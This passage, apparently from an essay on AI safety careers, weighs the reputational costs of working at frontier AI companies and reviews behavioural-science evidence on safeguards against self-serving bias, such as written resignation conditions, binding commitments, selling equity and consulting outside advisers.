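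Ellen thinks people should consider what happens when a whole community acts together. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at these companies, many people would realise something had gone wrong. Ellen would rather see the companies hire less talented people who looked less trustworthy. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that it still thought such jobs could be the best step for some of its readers. Another reply pointed out that the replacements would probably be less skilled and less worried about safety, and that the company would still advertise its safety work almost as effectively. Both sides could be right, because a boycott by a whole profession might damage a company's reputation even though one person's refusal wouldn't.

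Staff may also damage their own reputations. Mark Xu warned in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that people who had worked at a frontier company might later seem "corrupted". He compared them to someone who joins an oil company to reduce its emissions and loses the trust of climate campaigners. Xu worried about how the public would see safety staff after an AI disaster short of extinction, or if people came to dislike how companies were handling AI, though he didn't think the staff were corrupted.

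A reply gave three examples of researchers whose careers hadn't suffered. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and in two of Google's AI divisions, became chief scientist at the British equivalent. Beth Barnes founded METR after working at DeepMind and OpenAI. These examples show that working at an AI company was no barrier to a senior independent job in 2024, but Xu's point was about what will happen after a disaster, which they can't show.

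Since then, Americans have become more hostile to the AI industry, and Nolan reported in November 2026 on a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it. There is still no clear sign that former safety staff struggle to find independent work, and METR's shortage of qualified people suggests the opposite. But a researcher who hopes to work later as a regulator or independent critic should consider that joining a company might make this harder.

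### Safeguards

MacAskill suggests several protections for people who take lucrative jobs to give money away. They can join a community that shares their values, announce their intentions so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding deed. He also suggests trying the job for a year or two to find out how strong the pressures are. Safety staff could adapt most of these, for example by telling friends outside the company what would make them leave. Nobody has tested such measures at an AI company, but some evidence from elsewhere suggests which are likely to help.

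Knowing about the danger of bias probably isn't enough. In later experiments with the same lawsuit, Babcock and Loewenstein found that warning people about the bias didn't reduce it. Briefly explaining the bias and then asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700. An employee could do something similar once a year by writing out the best case for leaving.

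Some experimental evidence also supports writing down in advance what would make one resign. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) studied people who had put money into a product that then did badly. People usually keep backing such a choice, but they did so less when they had first set a minimum result that the product had to reach. The limit has to be specific, because someone who plans to leave "if things get too bad" may have a different idea of "too bad" by then. A trial year has the same problem unless the researcher writes down beforehand what would count as failure.

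Binding commitments can work, but few people want them. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't. An employee could make a similar commitment by promising to give a large sum to charity if they stay after the company crosses a stated limit.

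Giving away shares doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. According to Fore, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This greatly reduces their potential personal gain, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price. Staff who want to remove the conflict could sell their shares as soon as the rules allow and invest the money elsewhere.

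Outside advisers could help because they have less reason to believe what suits the company. The lawsuit experiment gives some indirect support for this, since people who read the evidence before they were assigned a side disagreed much less. The adviser should own no shares in an AI company and should not depend on one for work or funding, which rules out many people in a field this small. An adviser also can't see confidential test results, so an employee could still explain away a problem by saying outsiders don't know the full story. Employees could limit this by choosing conditions that the adviser can check from public information.
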